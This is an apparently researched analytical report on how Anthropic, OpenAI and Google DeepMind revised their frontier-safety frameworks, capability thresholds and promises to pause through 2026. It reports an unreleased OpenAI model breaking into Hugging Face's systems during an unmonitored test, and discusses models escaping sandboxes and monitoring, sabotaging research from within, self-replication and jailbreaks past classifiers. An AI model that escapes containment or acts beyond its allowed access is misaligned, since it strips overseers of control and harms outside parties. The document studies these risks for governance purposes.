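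| It has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

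Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A model also counts if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. A model that meets neither condition would not trigger either of the required delays, even if it could help people make biological weapons.

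In the first situation, Anthropic is promising to use its lead for safety work. If it is six months ahead and the work takes four months, it can finish before it resumes scaling. If the work takes a year, Anthropic may resume when a competitor catches up, even though its own model is as dangerous as before. A competitor could therefore end the delay by scaling faster.

Neither delay applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards, which is the main case in the argument about careless rivals. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. In November, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had since paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. This is some evidence that a developer will act alone. But a developer that pauses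 releases can keep training stronger models, so it gives up less of its lead than one that stops scaling.

### Judging who is ahead

Anthropic decides for itself whether it is in any of these situations, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Karnofsky says it is very hard to know how good competitors' safeguards are. It is also hard to know what their models can do, particularly those still in training or used only internally.

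Each additional competitor makes the problem worse. If there are four, and each has an independent 10% chance of secretly having a comparable model, the chance that none has one is 66%. Anthropic could therefore be 90% sure that it was ahead of each competitor and still not have clear evidence that it was ahead of them all.

A developer's default when it is uncertain therefore matters a great deal. Under an escape clause, the developer has promised to pause and needs a reason to continue. Under Appendix A, Anthropic may continue unless it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Two developers with the same poor information could do opposite things because they had made different kinds of promise. Karnofsky opposes pausing by default because it could commit Anthropic to a large sacrifice that nobody thought was a good idea. But a developer that may continue as long as it is uncertain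 has little reason to find out more.

Developers could reduce the uncertainty by showing one another what they have done. Karnofsky expects that Anthropic would publish its evidence, or offer to share it privately, if it could give strong assurance against catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend). This would help with the second situation, where competitors need to know about each other's safeguards. Establishing who is ahead is harder, because a developer would have to reveal how capable its secret models were.

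An outside body could look at every developer's confidential results and tell them only whether the condition for a delay had been met. Anthropic thinks that third parties should ideally decide which developers must show that their systems are safe, and whether those developers' arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do some of this work through voluntary arrangements until governments set up such a system.

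### When every developer cites the others

Critics object that conditional promises can excuse everyone. Suppose developer A promises to pause if and only if B does, and B makes the same promise about A. Both keep their promises if they both pause, but also if they both continue, in which case each can truthfully say that it is waiting for the other.

Karnofsky's short clause from 2024 has another weakness. If developer C has no commitments and is close to building the strongest model, A may drop its own commitments. Once A is close to overtaking B, B may then drop its commitments too, because A no longer follows any. One developer that never made commitments can therefore release all the others from theirs, one after another, without anyone breaking a rule or being dynamically inconsistent.

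METR's original clause discouraged this by requiring a developer that used the excuse to make an embarrassing admission to its staff and the authorities that its scaling was unsafe. The admission would deter developers only if somebody reacted to it, and Karnofsky doubts anyone would in the grey zone. A clause can also require a developer to stay safer than the rival it cites, as OpenAI's does.

Neither remedy gets a pause started, but one developer could go first for a short time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a period. The developer pauses for the first tenth of the period, then resumes scaling unless the rival has also paused. If the rival refuses, the developer gets 0.9 instead of 1. If the rival joins, the developer gets 2.7. The attempt is worthwhile if the rival has more than about a 6% chance of joining. The attempt would also help show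 which game they were playing, because a rival that trusted the offer and still refused would probably prefer to race. This assumes that the developer can make up lost ground. Going first is much riskier if even a short pause could decide the race.

### Support inside the companies

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a public statement in favour of joint action. They warn that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the resulting systems. They say that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the technical and governance tools to slow the whole field deliberately. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

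The signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wrote that the statement helps make the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Common knowledge helps because a developer that wrongly believes its rivals would rather race has no reason to propose a joint pause.

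The statement is modest evidence that the race is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than Karnofsky thinks, since senior people at several competing companies want at least the option of slowing down together. However, signing required little of them, and they asked for the means to slow down, not for a pause. Employees also don't decide what their companies do, although some of these signatories have a lot of influence. Karnofsky could still be right about the particular companies he had in mind, and a single unwilling competitor with a highly capable model and weak safeguards would be enough to prevent Anthropic's second situation.

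## How Anthropic changed its thresholds and its promise to pause

Williams and Freund note that Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It has now issued nine versions, and the latest, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic lists the changes in each version and usually gives a reason for them, so the RSP is the longest public record of how a developer treats its own plan as its models approach the thresholds.

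Under the current version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but doesn't need the Trust's consent. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may not hear of a change until it applies.

### Safety levels and the first promise

When Anthropic wrote the first version of its policy in September 2023, large language models were essentially chat programs. Anthropic wanted the policy to cover dangers that did not exist yet, so it defined a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards. Its models at the time were ASL-2. A model that could help someone make biological weapons, for example, would be ASL-3 and need stricter protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it had trouble specifying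 safeguards for models several generations away.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic ..." without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under this commitment, Anthropic would have to pause if a model reached ASL-3 before the safeguards were ready.

Anthropic expected some of the later safeguards to be too difficult for one company. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would help coordinate a response. The promise to pause did not depend on this hope, since the exception in the 2023 policy covered only an extreme emergency.

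### Version 2.0: fewer fixed rules

In October 2024, Anthropic kept its promise to pause in its policy but changed many of the conditions that would trigger a pause. The first version of the policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly the ability of a model to copy itself and keep running without human help. Any model that reached it would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It now believed that these abilities, at the level it had first considered, did not require ASL-3 safeguards.

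Anthropic also gave up fixed tests. Under the first version, the board approved tests in advance. Under version 2.0, staff had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using the best evidence available at the time. Anthropic said that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The change is hard to classify as stricter or looser, because staff now had to make a positive case for safety, which is a heavier burden than passing a test, but they also chose the evidence.

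Anthropic also dropped the 6× buffer, a safety margin based on effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing power. For example, three times the computing power, used three times as efficiently, gives nine times the effective compute. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model's effective compute was still about a sixth of the dangerous level. Anthropic concluded that nobody could yet predict such margins with confidence, and it now asked staff for informal estimates of how further scaling would affect the test results.

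In the same update, Anthropic admitted that it had not fully complied with the first version:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced the autonomy tests named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one domain, it had not designed the tests to establish the 6× buffer.

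Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than minimal risk to safety. It responded to the third by tracking such gaps better. In the other cases it changed the rules. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over better testing.

Version 2.0 also added restrictions, most importantly a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research and development (AI R&D), because such models could make AI progress too fast for anyone to assess the risks. Staff also had to write formal reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards and seek criticism from inside and outside the company. The first Anthropic model to need ASL-3 was still seven months away, so the company was not revising these rules to get a particular model past them.

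### Two changes just before ASL-3

Anthropic was much closer to a threshold when it made its next two changes. In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had a model at the level below. It released Claude Opus 4, its first ASL-3 model, 52 days later, on 22 May. The old promise would have required it to define the ASL-4 tests by then. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

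Version 2.1 also added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It split the AI R&D threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up scaling.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. It amended a footnote about which thieves the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state.

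Anthropic argued that the ASL-3 standard didn't need to cover employees who could steal a model, because there were too few of them to change the risk much. It worried that large numbers of users would get help with weapons from an unguarded model, and thought a jailbreak was more likely to allow this than a theft. In AI R&D, it thought the main danger was that a model would sabotage the company's work from within, which doesn't require theft.

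This reasoning might also have persuaded a planner in 2023. The timing still matters, because the policy required Anthropic to meet the security standard before deploying an ASL-3 model. Whether the old wording would have delayed the launch depends on how well Anthropic could already protect its models from its own staff.

### Activating ASL-3 as a precaution

Anthropic's precautionary move to ASL-3 at the launch of Claude Opus 4, described earlier, is the clearest case of the company following its original plan. To comply, it developed more accurate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. The design it had outlined in October 2024 combined classifiers with limits on who could use the model and how, slower after-the-fact checks, and a procedure for fixing new jailbreaks quickly.

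Anthropic had the resources for the safeguards and had them ready for the launch, so it never had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise. The episode shows that Anthropic would adopt safeguards it had the resources for, but it is much weaker evidence of what the company would have done if the safeguards had been late.

The safeguards were also less complete than Anthropic had believed. In August 2026 it disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and raised its past estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

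### Version 3.0: the end of the promise

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross another threshold, AI R&D-4, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The judgement had become more subjective than the company liked. If a model crossed AI R&D-4, the policy required Anthropic to identify how the model might pursue its own goals and explain what the company had done about the danger. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised a few months earlier when it launched the previous model.

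Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do, and separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. The stricter requirements are on the industry's list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic may still have to delay in two situations that depend on its competitors, but the new policy drops the general promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

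The reasons for this, including Karnofsky's, appear above in the case for deciding afresh. Anthropic also considered keeping the promise and defining the ASL-4 and ASL-5 safeguards so loosely that it could easily comply, but decided that this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Outsiders would have found that much harder to spot, because the wording of the promise would not have changed.

The rewrite changed the thresholds too. In place of AI R&D-4, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed five weeks later, has a threshold for models that the company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The new threshold is arguably stricter, since a model can be in a position to do damage before it can replace a junior researcher. But Anthropic's own plan at this threshold is to describe the models, its monitoring and the level of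 risk in public reports. It also expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard.

Anthropic now uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only as names for safeguards already in place. It thinks a list of required controls is too rigid for future models, so it instead describes what a developer should be able to show about the risk. This kind of standard is harder to evade on a technicality, but outsiders will have more trouble checking whether a developer has met it.

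### What replaced it

Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the evidence about its models' abilities, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little risk beyond that of competitors' models. This protects readers against the moving baseline described earlier, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from continuing to scale.

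The other new document is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals with target dates. Anthropic calls these "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its own progress. It says it will try not to lower a goal simply because it can't reach it. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* record that it reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing its automated system with several months of bounty results.

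That counts in favour of goals that are not backed by a threat. However, Anthropic had been moderately confident of success from the start, and the goal did not require it to hold back a model. Williams and Freund value the Roadmap and the Risk Reports for their transparency, but point out that both still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Outside checks have since become stronger. Version 3.2, of 29 April 2026, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic and must have reason to be candid. They see a nearly unredacted version of the report and may publish criticism, apart from confidential details. Without a request from the Trust, Anthropic must arrange a review only if the report covers a model past the automated-R&D threshold and the public version leaves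 out important information.

### Moving the automated-R&D threshold

Since February 2026, Anthropic has twice redefined the threshold for counting a model as "highly capable". Both changes concern the threshold's second condition, a doubling in the speed of AI progress.

Version 3.0 referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers thought this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the rate of progress. In version 3.1, released on 2 April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress itself. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research.

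Version 3.1 required progress to be at least twice the rate expected today without significant help from AI. Version 3.4, of 8 July, also requires it to be at least twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed sustained over at least three generations of models without such help.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that progress averaged 8 units a year from 2018 to 2024, and that the fastest sustained rate without AI's help was 10. Suppose also that research has since become harder, so that the rate would now be 6 without AI but is 13 with it.

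| Version | What Anthropic compares progress with | Rate needed | Does 13 meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | The average for 2018 to 2024 (8) | 16 | No |
| 3.1 | The rate expected now without AI (6) | 12 | Yes |
| 3.4 | Both that rate (6) and the fastest sustained rate without AI (10) | 20 | No |

In this example, Anthropic's April change lowered the threshold, and its July change raised it above its original level. With other numbers, the April change could raise the threshold, but the July change can never make it easier to reach. Version 3.1 also required only that the trend "could lead" to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.4 requires this to seem likely.

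Anthropic explained that it had discussed a case much like this one, in which AI makes progress far faster than it would otherwise be, but the overall pace is steady or slowing. It decided that such a case should not meet the threshold, because the pace might stay the same if other obstacles kept cancelling out AI's help. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and Anthropic concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". But AI accounts for more than half of all progress in the example (7 units of 13). If the other obstacles eased, the pace could rise quickly, and the company would have had less warning than under version 3.1.

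Meanwhile, the models were improving. In June, a month before version 3.4, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks weren't hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

Anthropic also rewrote its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, in version 3.3 of 26 May. Previously, a model crossed it by significantly helping, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now the model has to be able to replace one of the few hundred or so specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit. This requires more of the model, but the threshold now also covers weapons that would do about as much harm as past catastrophes such as COVID-19, where the old wording covered only far more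 destructive ones. Anthropic also suggests using the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for what a team could otherwise do, so that the threshold doesn't become harder to cross as rivals' models improve.

### The changes side by side

The table lists the main changes since the first version. Whether a change counts as loosening or tightening is sometimes a matter of judgement.

| Date | Loosened | Tightened | Reason stated |
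|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 (2.0) | Replication threshold became a checkpoint; no preset tests or 6× buffer; six months between tests instead of three | AI R&D threshold; formal reports on capabilities and safeguards; more outside advice | Fixed methods go out of date, and rushed tests are worse |
| 31 March 2025 (2.1) | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Threshold for help to state weapons programmes; review of all thresholds after each upgrade of safeguards | Dangerous abilities don't come in neat levels |
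| 14 May 2025 (2.2) | ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | None | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question |
| 22 May 2025 (no new version) | None | ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution | Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low |
| 24 February 2026 (3.0) | No general promise to pause alone | Risk Reports, Roadmaps and some external review | Unclear thresholds, slow governments, and safeguards beyond one company's reach |
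| 2 April 2026 (3.1) | New baseline for automated R&D, which could make the threshold easier or harder to reach | Explicit statement that Anthropic may pause in other cases | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| 29 April 2026 (3.2) | None | Trust can request external reviews, approves reviewers and gets regular briefings | None given |
| 26 May 2026 (3.3) | A model must replace scarce weapons experts, not just help | Threshold covers less destructive weapons | To follow the threat more closely |
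| 8 July 2026 (3.4) | Automated-R&D threshold harder to reach; full Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular staff; reports may describe the position 30 days earlier | Anthropic must disclose that it has removed material from a public report | The threshold should mark the start of self-improvement; some information is too sensitive to share widely |

Anthropic now publishes more and gives outsiders a larger role than it did in 2023. But it has weakened nearly all the requirements that could force it to stop, and it has not restored any of those it removed.

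Several times, Anthropic loosened a rule shortly before or after a model got close to the relevant threshold. The timing alone can't show whether the company was giving way to commercial pressure or found the rule's faults only when it had to apply it, since either would lead to changes at such moments.

### How near was the threshold?

In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but mainly because of later evidence, such as its own tests. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed on the basis of the report alone. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility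 of AI greatly speeding up research long before it could automate it.

The second report came out on 14 August and described Anthropic's position as of 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in the private version, quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

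In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the risk from these models was low. It also thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

A separate METR study helps to explain why they were unsure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the study's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's own contribution to research. Evidence with a range that wide can't show whether the company was above or below a factor of two.

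The public has even less evidence to judge by. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing.

The evaluators had fewer rights when they reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions. They too thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, a reason that gets weaker with each new model.

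### Declaring the threshold met

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale that it had met the automated-R&D threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on anything its current models had done. The day before the announcement, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

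The two statements are compatible, because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one that it observes. Counting expected doublings makes sense because by the time test results show that progress has sped up, the research behind them is already over. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened.

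In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, a developer would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. The July redefinition fits this prediction fairly well, but the November announcement doesn't, because Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have waited for clearer evidence or rewritten the definition again.

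However, the announcement committed Anthropic to much less than it would have under version 2.2, the 2025 policy. That version also had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, defined somewhat differently, and a model that crossed it would have needed safeguards beyond ASL-3 before Anthropic could continue. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must pursue ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble, test its models' goals more systematically, and report on the results. This fits the argument in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff find it easier to report a danger honestly when the report doesn't trigger a pause.

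It is less clear whether the stricter parts of the policy now apply. Compulsory external review and the delays that depend on competitors concern models that Anthropic concludes have crossed this threshold, and it has not reached that conclusion about any released model. Anthropic might still have to delay if it expected to build such a model imminently and was clearly in the lead. It wrote in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications.

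Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic had set the November delay in releases at six weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress but described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he did not name a capability or test that would change its view.

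## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others changed their thresholds

Anthropic has revised its safety framework more often than its main competitors have. OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework and announced a rewrite, and Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI still has a rule to stop development at its highest danger level, but in 2025 it changed what triggers the rule and what lifts it. Google DeepMind has mostly added levels to its framework.

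### OpenAI's rule for stopping

In December 2023, OpenAI tracked four kinds of danger: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. It planned to grade each model in every area with the same tests, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if its grades with safeguards were "medium" or lower, and develop it further only if they were "high" or lower. If this rule stopped development, work to make the model safer could continue. OpenAI described a pause as a last resort, but one that might be necessary.

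The April 2025 promise to halt at the critical level is stricter than the 2023 rule because it makes no exception for safety work. The 2023 rule would also have let a developer that already had good enough safeguards continue without pausing.

But OpenAI also made the condition for resuming vaguer. It dropped the second grade because it had concluded that repeating the capability tests on a protected model was a flawed way to judge safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse dangerous requests might score badly on those tests but still help someone who knew how to get around the refusals. The Safety Advisory Group now reviews evidence about each safeguard and judges whether together they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This is probably a better way to assess safeguards, but outsiders can no longer check the decision against a grade.

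A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the new version was clearly better than the old one, with a more sensible structure and much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the critic thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI had not said how sure it needed to be that its safeguards worked.

OpenAI loosened its testing schedule too. In 2023 it planned to test models before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled. Since 2025, it has had to test every model the framework covers before release, but it tests at a chosen point during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could already pose a severe risk. A rule to halt development works only if someone tests the model during development, so the halt now depends on those forecasts. Anthropic had dropped its own compute-based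 safety margin six months earlier.

### Fewer ways to become critical

OpenAI also rewrote the critical level itself. The table compares the two versions.

| Area | Critical in December 2023 | Critical in April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal | The same, except that "all software" became many well-defended critical systems | Easier to reach |
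| Biological and chemical weapons | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, helps anyone at all create a known one, or does the whole job itself | No longer includes helping anyone create a known threat | Harder to reach |
| AI research | Does AI research with full autonomy | Outperforms human research scientists, or makes AI progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | Harder to reach |
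| Replication and escape | Survives and copies itself in the outside world, or gets its own weights past current security | No critical level | Removed |
| Persuasion | Can persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest | No critical level | Removed |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | As for biological and chemical weapons | No critical level | Removed |

In expert-led tests that OpenAI reported, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. These results would not have met the first condition of the 2023 cybersecurity threshold, which required success against all software, though Astra might still have met the second condition, which OpenAI left unchanged. OpenAI's change to the first condition made its stop rule easier to trigger in the one area where a model has since triggered it, which is evidence against the idea that the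 rules only get looser.

In most other areas, the changes loosened the thresholds. In 2023, OpenAI would have classed a model that let an untrained person make a known biological weapon as "critical". It would now class the model only as "high", so it could continue developing it.

OpenAI's new threshold for AI research is also far more demanding. Its 2023 example of fully autonomous research was a model that found and confirmed a way to double computing efficiency. Its 2025 example is an improvement like that from o1 to o3 in only four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks at the 2024 pace, a fivefold speedup. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling in the speed of progress. The two companies measure from different baselines, but a developer progressing three times as fast as before would probably have crossed Anthropic's threshold and not this part of OpenAI's.

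OpenAI gave reasons for the removals. It tracks a danger only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that society as a whole would have to deal with much of the problem. It thought people outside classified settings could not properly study nuclear weapons development. It also thought nobody yet understood replication well enough to justify a threshold, so it made replication a research topic and said it might track it later.

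Anthropic had already downgraded its own replication threshold, but for a different reason. It judged stronger safeguards unnecessary at that level. The original threshold may have been a poor one, since two competitors reached the same result by different arguments. Each may also have found it easier to drop a threshold that the other was dropping.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

OpenAI's 2023 framework had no provision for careless rivals. The company added its escape clause, described earlier, in 2025.

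Before using the clause, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously what the rival has done. This is fairly easy for a released model, which its staff can test, but not for one that the rival uses only in secret. OpenAI may lower its requirements only in the area concerned, so a rival's careless release of a hacking model would not justify weaker protection against biological weapons. It must also share information to show that it is still more protective than the rival.

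Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk from other deployments". If competitors' models already gave hackers much the same help, the group could accept weaker safeguards. OpenAI would then not have to announce that it had lowered its requirements, because the written requirements would not have changed.

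The thresholds are better protected against this kind of moving baseline. OpenAI compares the help a model gives novices in making biological weapons with the help available from 2021 tools. Google DeepMind, according to METR, uses a baseline without generative AI. A model's measured danger therefore does not fall when a competitor releases a similar model.

OpenAI relied on the strength of its own safeguards when it decided that Astra was fit for release, and did not cite its rivals. In its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company has since called for developers to pace their work collectively, with government measures to change their incentives and help them monitor one another. It said it would publish concrete proposals soon.

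### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI had meant to update its framework before any model reached the critical level, but it had to classify Astra under the 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes most of the framework as dating from 2023, although the instruction to halt at the critical level until safeguards exist is from 2025.

Astra was one reason for the rewrite. The other was that, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that nobody was monitoring the model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

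OpenAI had already warned in 2025 that a model able to get past its sandboxes (isolated environments for running code) and monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk. In 2026 it mainly learned that it had misjudged how close a particular model was to doing this. That is a good reason to test and monitor models earlier, but it does not by itself bear on whether OpenAI should stop when a model becomes critical.

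OpenAI does not seem to have published a rewritten framework by early December 2026, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether it will keep its promise to halt. In August, it said the new version would bring together its safeguards for training and deployment. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it wrote that the framework requires safeguards for a model like Astra even when only OpenAI's staff use it. That requirement remains in force once OpenAI has specified its safeguards and the halt no longer applies.

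OpenAI went further on 28 September, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) on a frontier model. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of full, evidence-based argument that regulators expect in aviation and nuclear power.

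Requiring a safety case for every run could turn out to be a stronger stop rule than OpenAI's present one, under which it halts if it finds that a model is critical. OpenAI would have to stop whenever it could not make a convincing argument for going on, which would include much of what Karnofsky calls the grey zone. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and has published only initial guidelines. It was still working on a framework to turn them into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the safeguards the company uses at each stage, from sandboxes during research to protection against misuse after release.

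OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. The Preparedness Framework sets out OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI could therefore drop a voluntary rule from the Preparedness Framework without changing the document it wrote for regulators.

### The dispute over the preparedness team

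In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin's account of the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the company made senior staff in existing teams responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and described the change as streamlining before a public share sale. Nobody appeared to have lost their job.

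OpenAI denied the Financial Times report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety. The newspaper did not withdraw its story. Constantin points out that both sides agree that senior staff in different teams now handle different areas. They disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists.

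OpenAI's 2023 framework required the Preparedness team to look for dangers that nobody had listed and to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. Anyone who wanted to change the framework had to make the case in that report, with the evidence for and against. The 2025 version gives the team none of these duties. Instead, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI also removed a line saying that leadership would consult the board when choosing the group's members.

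The reorganisation in July therefore did not break any rule in the 2025 framework, whichever account of it is right. The earlier loss of the team's written duties may matter more for the stop rule. If OpenAI weakens a threshold in the next version of the framework, no written rule now requires staff to present the evidence against doing so. Specialists for each area may also be slow to notice a danger that is not assigned to any of them, unless the head of safety makes somebody responsible for looking for such dangers.

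### Google DeepMind's added levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one if, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company has published four versions of *The Frontier Safety Framework*, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

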